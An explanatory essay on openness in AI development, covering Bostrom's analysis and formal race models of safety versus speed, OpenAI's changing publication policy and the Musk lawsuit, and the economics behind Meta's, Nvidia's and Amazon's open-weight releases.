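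Openness also affects which groups have a chance of winning. Free algorithms favor whoever already owns the computers, mostly governments and large companies, if computing power is the bottleneck. They help small groups if the bottleneck is one last idea, because a small group then needs to find only that idea. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple formula. Suppose a project needs *k* ideas, and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one while a large group has probability *q*. The group is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 50%, the group is five times as likely to find one idea but more than 3,000 times as likely to find five. Publishing four of the five ideas reduces the group's advantage to a factor of five.

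Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, partly because open development encourages developers to use the same designs, so the AIs may share the same flaw. He also points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

### Help from outside

One important advantage of openness for the control problem is that outsiders can help with safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders may be less biased. They may also care more about safety relative to performance, since they have less to gain from the product.

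An unusually careful developer might be worse off if it lets less careful people in. Bostrom adds in a note that most groups will consider themselves unusually careful whether or not they are, so this exception is a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Openness might also reduce the pressure to hurry. A developer that expects to share in the benefits even if it loses the race has less reason to put speed before safety. Open publication today could create that expectation by establishing a norm, or by committing developers to promises they can't easily abandon.

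### An invented example of a lead and a delay

We can compare these effects by asking whether the leading developer can finish its safety work before the next one catches up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months for safety work. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the leader shares | Lead | Safety delay | Can it afford the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 4 months | Yes, with two months left |
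| Code, and outsiders don't help | 1 month | 4 months | No |
| Code, and outsiders help a great deal | 1 month | 3 weeks | Yes, barely |
| Safety methods only, and outsiders help a little | 6 months | 3 months | Yes, with three months left |

Once openness has cut the lead to a month, outside help has to remove more than three-quarters of the delay. That might happen if the delay comes from having too few people looking for flaws. It is less likely if the work consists of long tests that must be run one after another.

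A lead allows the leader to be cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will be, since it could spend its six months selling a product or extending its lead. A short lead is also less of a problem if the runner-up agrees to wait. So the example supports Bostrom's argument only if the leader is fairly careful and can't get such an agreement.

### What to open, and when

Bostrom therefore judges different kinds of openness differently. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals, values and governance, because it helps projects with widely shared aims and gives rivals less to fear. He considers openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race. He thinks openness about science and code is good in the near term but dangerous late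 in the race, when it would take away the time a leader needs to be careful.

A developer might therefore start open and close later. Anything it publishes long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. But Bostrom argues that a developer that can close whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to sharing anything, so its early openness offers no protection against monopoly. A developer may also close under pressure rather than by plan. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing tends to promote secrecy.

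In a 2016 response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna divided technical information further. She considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from them. She also thought it would be hard to verify how much a company was sharing, and suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

Weights are harder to fit into this scheme. A laboratory can publish a paper on safety testing without publishing its training code, but releasing weights benefits safety and narrows the lead at the same time.

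### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose welfare counts. A person-affecting view, in his usage, gives priority to people who already exist. About 1% of the world's population dies each year, so on this view a superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing would be worth having soon. This gives a strong argument for anything that speeds up AI, even if it adds some risk.

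An impersonal view gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small reduction in the risk could justify delaying advanced AI by years. On this view, the leading developer's ability to pause matters far more than having the technology sooner.

In another note, Bostrom gives another reason people alive today might prefer a close race. If a future civilisation is astronomically rich, an individual gains much more by going from no share to a small share than from a small share to a large one. A close race makes it more likely that many people get at least a small share.

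### The race model

The worry about close competition is based on a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

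A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, in which case the reduction only adds ε to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

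Now suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To catch up, the second team has to go Δ below the leader's safety level, *s*, which gives it a payoff of *s* − Δ if it wins. Accepting defeat gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the two teams are nearly tied, this level is close to zero.

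Putting numbers into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, the risk surprisingly rises from nothing to 42% as the teams learn more. A team that knows nothing has little reason to take risks because it can't tell whether the race is close, while two teams that can see they are nearly level both have a strong reason. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. But the risk is never higher when teams know nothing than when they know more. Bostrom cites the model in his 2017 paper as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities.

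Openness about code narrows the differences in capability, which has the same effect in the model as lowering µ, and it may add teams. Both usually raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust, which would lower enmity, *e*. When everyone knows all the capabilities and the number of teams is fixed, the risk depends only on µ/*e*, so publication that halved both the differences in capability and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged. Nobody has measured either quantity for real AI developers, so the model can't show which effect is larger.

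It does suggest looking for ways to reduce enmity without giving away code. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to one such method, a company's promise to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. If rivals believed the promise, they would have less to lose if that company won the race.

### Is the winner certain, and does it take everything?

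In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, along with a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is very high, the original result holds, and with enough enmity it is more dangerous for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each side to know only its own. When decisiveness is lower, it is safer for everyone to know all the capabilities. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and those who learn they are close gain less by cutting corners, because luck may decide the race anyway.

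They give the 1950s missile race as an example. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief, so the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had about 40, and it learned that the Soviets had four. Better information would probably have made that race calmer. Anyone who uses the 2013 result to argue for hiding capabilities therefore has to show that a small lead in AI would be decisive.

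The prize may also be smaller than the model assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race and includes a "winner's advantage" that ranges from nothing to winner-takes-all. Without this variable, according to the paper, losing the race would be treated as equally bad as losing control of the AI. The 2013 model can represent a smaller prize through lower enmity, but Bostrom's argument about pausing is most persuasive if a developer that falls behind for a few months has lost for good.

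### Who cuts corners?

Bostrom argues that a close race between developers is dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the danger depends on the developer who is behind. In their model, competitors learn about a technology over time and can wait until they understand it better. A competitor that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that is level has less need to gamble. If the rivals are bitter enemies, the dangerous position is between these two, where a competitor can still win but only by taking risks.

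Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is weak evidence about what companies would do, since players in a laboratory game aren't heads of AI companies. Still, if trailing developers are more reckless, publishing code could lower the risk by letting them catch up without unsafe development. This is the best reason to doubt that a closer race is always more dangerous.

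No one can stop partway in the 2013 model, either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if everyone else paused, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In its model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

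If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, they may keep racing until disaster is certain. But more transparency isn't always better. When the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and only very fast news removes the problem. The relevant information is whether a rival is still training larger models, which a company could reveal without publishing any code. This fits Bostrom's view that openness about plans and openness about code should be judged separately.

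*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than the 2013 model. In the 2025 model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because its cost appears identically in every player's calculation and cancels out. In the 2013 model, a worse catastrophe does deter developers, because it makes losing to a rival seem mild by comparison, which amounts to lower enmity. Publishing alarming evidence about risk would therefore make developers more careful in the 2013 model but change nothing in the 2025 model.

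### Does safety cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each precaution a team takes lowers its score. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The objection seems right for ordinary faults, since few customers want a system that ignores their instructions. It is less reassuring about faults that appear only after the system has become powerful, because a developer could win the race before anyone noticed them.

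Racing may also make safety work less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that many tests and safeguards work only for a limited range of capabilities. If developers push past that range, the safety research they were relying on loses much of its value. This strengthens Bostrom's case for keeping time in reserve and makes it less likely that outside help could make up for a lost lead.

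His most confident verdict, that sharing safety techniques is unambiguously good, is also too strong. Stafford and colleagues show that making a risky technology somewhat safer can encourage competitors to use it sooner, or to use a more dangerous version, just as better brakes might encourage a driver to go faster. In their model, these responses can outweigh the safety improvement, though beyond a certain level of safety further improvements always help. Sharing safety techniques is probably still wise.

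### Bostrom's view in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the value of a late pause, this time considering only people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any *x* below about 97%.

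This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the actual system, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months. The leading developer could create such a pause by using up its lead over competitors. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up.

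The lead therefore matters even to someone who cares only about people alive today, which complicates the contrast Bostrom drew in 2017. Publishing code might bring those people the benefits sooner, but publishing it at a late stage could deprive them of the short pause that would do most to keep them alive.

In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective, but set that aside and might never do it. The omission favors speed, since future generations are the main reason for accepting a long delay. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

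By his own estimates, a leader may also have little time to pause. The best pause in his scenarios often lasts from several months to a few years, but he puts the current lead, whoever holds it, at a small number of months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are close, the two sides could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

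## OpenAI's move from open research to closed models

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work. By March 2023 it would not disclose even the size of its best model, and in August 2025 it started publishing the weights of language models again. Its leaders gave reasons at each step, some in public and some in emails disclosed in a lawsuit. Those reasons are the best evidence of whether they saw openness as a duty or only as useful for a time.

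### The founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested using a non-profit so that the technology "belongs to the world".

That December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release every model. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI undertook only to "seek to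 open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

It is unclear whether OpenAI's launch announcement included the word "safely". In the version now on OpenAI's site, the founders hope for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text the same day, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely" instead. A blogger quoted the sentence without "safely" six days later, so both wordings were probably in circulation from the start. If the original included "safely", OpenAI attached a condition to openness from its first day.

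Levy also asked whether OpenAI would empower any Dr. Evil who used its work. Altman replied with a strategic argument based on a forecast that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued against the forecast within a week, in *Should AI Be Open?*. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong worry, because anyone who could control the first superintelligence at all would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race of the kind that worries Bostrom, between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Good's only hope is to attract the best researchers and build a lead. If she publishes her designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while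 she is still testing.

Alexander assumed that powerful AI is hard to control and that it arrives in a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within perhaps a month. He accepted that OpenAI's plan would make much more sense if progress were slow and AI easy to control. Progress over the next decade came through a long series of models, which counts in favor of the founders, although a sudden jump could still happen later. Developers have not solved the problem of control.

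He was less persuasive about power. He expected governments to break up an AI monopoly as they had threatened to break up Microsoft, and he thought even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction. Anyone who fears permanent tyranny could disagree, as they could with Bostrom's singleton.

### A private plan to share less

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Hassabis was OpenAI's chief competitor, but Musk passed the message on to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted the argument. Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally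 OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), taken from the court record.

OpenAI (2024) first made Sutskever's email public in March 2024, after Musk sued, as proof that Musk knew the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) In the main text of its post, OpenAI cut the quotation off before the remark about recruitment, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted in full the next day.

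The email is strong evidence that, only three weeks after the launch, the founders regarded openness about science as temporary. It is much weaker evidence about what they had promised, because Altman had just told the public that all of the group's work would be available to everyone, and a private understanding among the founders doesn't change what donors and new recruits had heard.

### The charter

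In April 2018, OpenAI published a version of this plan in a charter, which Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI included in testimony to Congress that month. OpenAI said that it published most of its research, but that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice to be open early, become more guarded later, and share safety work freely throughout. It also has the weakness Bostrom identified, because OpenAI alone would decide when to become more guarded.

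The charter gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less. It didn't mention commercial rivals in that passage, but OpenAI's need for money was growing. The founding donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. Its leaders had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. They announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

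OpenAI's tax filings also changed. Willison compared them and found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine filings, and the last change removed every mention of safety. OpenAI said the wording had changed to serve the same goal. It still discusses safety prominently elsewhere.

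### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The language model was trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any passage. Given an invented opening about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a fluent news story with quotations from a made-up scientist. OpenAI disclosed that this was the best of ten attempts.

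When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and the smallest of four versions of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the results. In May it decided to release the larger versions one at a time, while giving selected researchers early access to the biggest ones.

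| Public release, 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI worked with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles. In a later survey, the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the largest model, an early use of the idea now called marginal risk.

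The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies. Researchers at the University of Texas studied how easily software could detect the output of fine-tuned versions, and a group at the University of Oregon studied bias. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI considered this too unreliable to use alone. For example, if one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written.

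By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and it published the full model.

### Publicity, or a breach of scientific norms?

Many researchers were scornful of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Journalists had tried the full model before most scientists could, and headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" gave OpenAI a great deal of publicity. In the online magazine *The Gradient*, Hugh Zhang argued for release by comparing GPT-2 to Photoshop, which does limited damage partly because everyone knows people can fake photographs.

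The complaint about reproducibility was sound. OpenAI had made scientific claims about a model that other scientists couldn't examine, and publishing a version a twelfth of the size only partly fixed this. The accusation of a publicity stunt is harder to prove. OpenAI gained attention, but it also spent nine months on studies and then gave the model away, which a company interested only in headlines had little need to do. It could also have been both sincere about the danger and pleased with the coverage.

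Withholding the weights didn't prevent others from reproducing the model for long. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release another but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI staff and others. He later helped found EleutherAI, a group that built open alternatives to OpenAI's next model.

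The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a laboratory could release a model in steps and learn something between them. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the delay helped, that GPT-2 was too incoherent over long passages to be useful to criminals, or that misuse went unnoticed. A reassuring result for GPT-2 is also weak evidence about much more capable models.

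### From selling access to keeping the recipe secret

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. When it began selling access through an API in June 2020, it gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and an API let it cut off customers who misused the models. It still published GPT-3's size and an outline of its training data. It also continued to release the weights of some other models, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper in 2022.

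When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld information about how the model was built. Its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report did include a long account of GPT-4's risks and the measures taken against them, in keeping with the charter's promise to share safety work. But Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that outsiders couldn't judge where the model might be biased or unsafe without knowing what data it was trained on.

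Competition and safety each make sense as a reason on their own. GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build, and several well-funded rivals wanted to build a similar model. The details that would help those rivals could also help careless developers, as Alexander argued with his example of Dr. Amoral. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," which is an odd way to describe a change he had already recommended in January 2016.

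Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart here because both are reasons for secrecy. A leader who accepts Bostrom's argument can even count competition as a safety reason, since a lead allows time for caution. The timing of a later move toward openness wouldn't distinguish the motives either. Once rivals publish models that are nearly as good, secrecy earns less money and release adds less risk, so both motives would lead to more openness at the same time.

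Decisions where the motives conflict would be more informative. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to show its methods in confidence to independent experts, and to keep a dangerous model private even if it loses customers by doing so. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific value. If those advisers had published what they saw and recommended, outsiders would have had better evidence than OpenAI's word.

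### The wrong side of history

On January 31, 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. In the same discussion, Altman said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

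When Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history," he could have meant only that it had backed the losing strategy. The phrase sounds like a moral admission, but he didn't say that OpenAI had wronged anyone.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model by fine-tuning it, then released both under a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. It kept the training data and code private, so the models are open-weight but not fully open. It also kept its strongest models closed, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

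OpenAI's stated reasons for the release included access for poorer countries and small organisations, and the needs of customers who want to run models on their own machines. Altman also welcomed the prospect of the world building on American technology "based on democratic values". Later that month, he told the broadcaster CNBC that without such a release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this was a major factor in the decision, though not the only one.

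These reasons would have made sense to the founders in 2015, who also wanted to stop a rival, then Google, from dominating AI. But Altman had once promised to share whatever the group developed with everyone, and OpenAI was now offering a second-best model while it sold the best one.

### What the lawsuit decided

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given it about $38 million. His claim involved openness from early on. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, she noted Musk's contention that he had attached two terms to his gifts, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft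 Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her as calling the evidence unclear.

A year earlier, she had considered the same evidence in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) and found no contract or gift document with terms, only emails and similar messages. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk could show that a charitable trust existed, meaning a legally enforceable duty to use the gifts for a particular purpose. She did cite the open-source clause in the certificate of incorporation, and held that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest.

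That clause would have been difficult to enforce on its own. A company that must "seek" to open-source technology "when applicable" can usually argue that the condition hasn't been met. OpenAI had also replaced the clause in April 2020 with a commitment to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, which selling subscriptions might satisfy. In October 2025, before the trial, Musk dropped his claim that an implied contract existed.

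On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken one. OpenAI's lawyers had argued at trial that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, The Decoder reports. Musk told his followers that he would appeal.

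The case therefore did not resolve the dispute over the promise of openness. Even a successful appeal on timing might not resolve it, because most of the testimony concerned money and control. A complaint about openness alone would probably have even more trouble with the time limit, since OpenAI announced in 2018 that it expected to publish less and publicly withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

### A duty or a means?

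The argument that OpenAI had a duty to be open rests on what it told other people. It asked for donations as a charity, wrote open-sourcing into its certificate, and told the tax authorities that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities. Altman's promise to Levy had no exceptions for competition or cost. OpenAI also declared in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone legally or morally bound to put another's interests first.

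The private record suggests that OpenAI's motives were strategic. Altman's first concern in May 2015 was that Google should not be the first to develop advanced AI. Musk wrote in April 2016 that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Sutskever valued sharing research because it helped recruitment, and he expected the sharing to end. Even the charter's duty is to benefit humanity, and publication is one way to do that, so OpenAI could consistently publish less if it believed that publishing had become harmful. Its later decisions also fit strategic motives, since it became more secretive as its lead grew more valuable and released weights again when Chinese developers were winning users.

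The people who ran OpenAI treated openness mainly as a means to an end, but a promise made for strategic reasons is still binding. If researchers turned down better-paid jobs because OpenAI said it would share its work, or donors gave money on that understanding, OpenAI owed them something whatever Sutskever and Musk had agreed in private. It could answer that circumstances had changed, or that keeping the promise would have endangered people who were never party to it. The safety reason might justify breaking the promise because of that danger. The competitive reason could justify it only if OpenAI also showed that losing its lead would have left the public worse off.

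## Meta's Llama models and openness as a way to compete

While OpenAI kept its best models private, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, became the best-known American company to publish the weights of large language models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told developers and investors that publishing the weights was good for both the world and Meta.

Meta offered its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. That July Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and build products on it. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests. Meta says training that version took 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the rate Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, that would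 cost about $62 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

On July 23, 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He called the models open source, though they didn't meet the usual definitions.

Part of the letter is about Meta's interests. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must never depend on a competitor's closed technology, and complained about the fees and rules that Apple imposes on app developers. To avoid such dependence, he wanted other companies to build tools and chips around Llama, which they wouldn't do if only Meta used it. He thought Meta would give up little by publishing Llama, because competition was too intense for any one model to offer a large advantage for long. Closed developers would lose revenue if they gave their models away, but he wrote that "selling access to AI models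 isn't our business model". He also recalled that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them.

Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and be safer because more people could examine them. He expected large institutions with plenty of computing power to keep small wrongdoers in check. He also argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, since its spies could steal the weights, and would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

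Both sets of claims are strategic, because they judge openness by its effects. If publishing stopped benefiting Meta, the claims about the world might still be true, but Meta would no longer have its own reasons to publish. Zuckerberg told developers that open source AI was "a platform that will be around for the long term", which invited them to rely on it. Three months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta made.

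The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports a simpler explanation from sceptics, that Meta had come late to AI and was trying to "blow open the field" with a free model. This differs from Zuckerberg's account mostly in tone, since a company that is behind has few customers to lose by giving its model away.

### Why a company gives away what it could sell

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in a 2002 essay that smart companies try to make their products' complements cheap.

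Suppose a customer will pay at most 100 for a working AI system, which needs both chips and a model. If the model costs 40, the chipmaker can charge at most 60, but if the model is free, it can charge up to 100. With a million such customers, the chipmaker could gain up to 40 million from a free model, so it could spend anything less than that to build one and give it away, and still profit. The company that used to charge 40 for its model loses those sales.

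The chipmaker gains this much only if it has little competition. Otherwise rivals will undercut it, and customers will keep most of the 40. It also needs a large market share, because a chipmaker with a tenth of the sales would pay the whole cost of the model and get at most a tenth of the benefit.

Customers can gain from a free model even if the chipmaker has no competition. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot showed why in 1838 with the example of copper and zinc, which together make brass. Suppose some customers will pay more than others, so that 100 − *P* of them buy when the chips and model together cost *P*, and ignore the cost of production. If two companies set their prices separately, each charges about 33. About 33 customers then buy, paying about 67 each, and each company earns about 1,111. If the model is free, the chipmaker does best by charging 50. Then 50 customers buy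 and the chipmaker earns 2,500, which is more than the two companies earned together, while each customer pays less.

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that a company gains by releasing its code if the extra profit from complementary products exceeds the profit it could have made by selling the code. On this account, a company may stop releasing models because complementary products earn it less or because selling the models could earn it more.

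Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a competitor that learns from whatever the first developer publishes. In their model, openness also brings the first developer more users, whose activity makes its technology cheaper to adapt later. The developer is more open when this effect is weak or very strong, and less open in between, to limit what the competitor learns. They also find that a law requiring transparency can reduce investment and leave people worse off, which supports Bostrom's distinction between one company choosing to publish and a rule that makes everyone do so.

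### Nvidia, Amazon and Meta

Nvidia fits the example best because it sells most of the chips that run AI models and publishes the weights of its own Nemotron models. Someone who downloads a free model usually needs Nvidia's chips to run it, either their own or a cloud company's.

Amazon's position is similar, except that it rents out computing instead of selling chips. On December 1, 2026, it released the weights of a model called Ergo. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Anyone may run Ergo on another company's machines, so Amazon gains only from those who choose its own. Amazon has also invested billions in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. A free model that matched Claude would hurt both businesses, while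 a cheap, weaker one is less of a threat.

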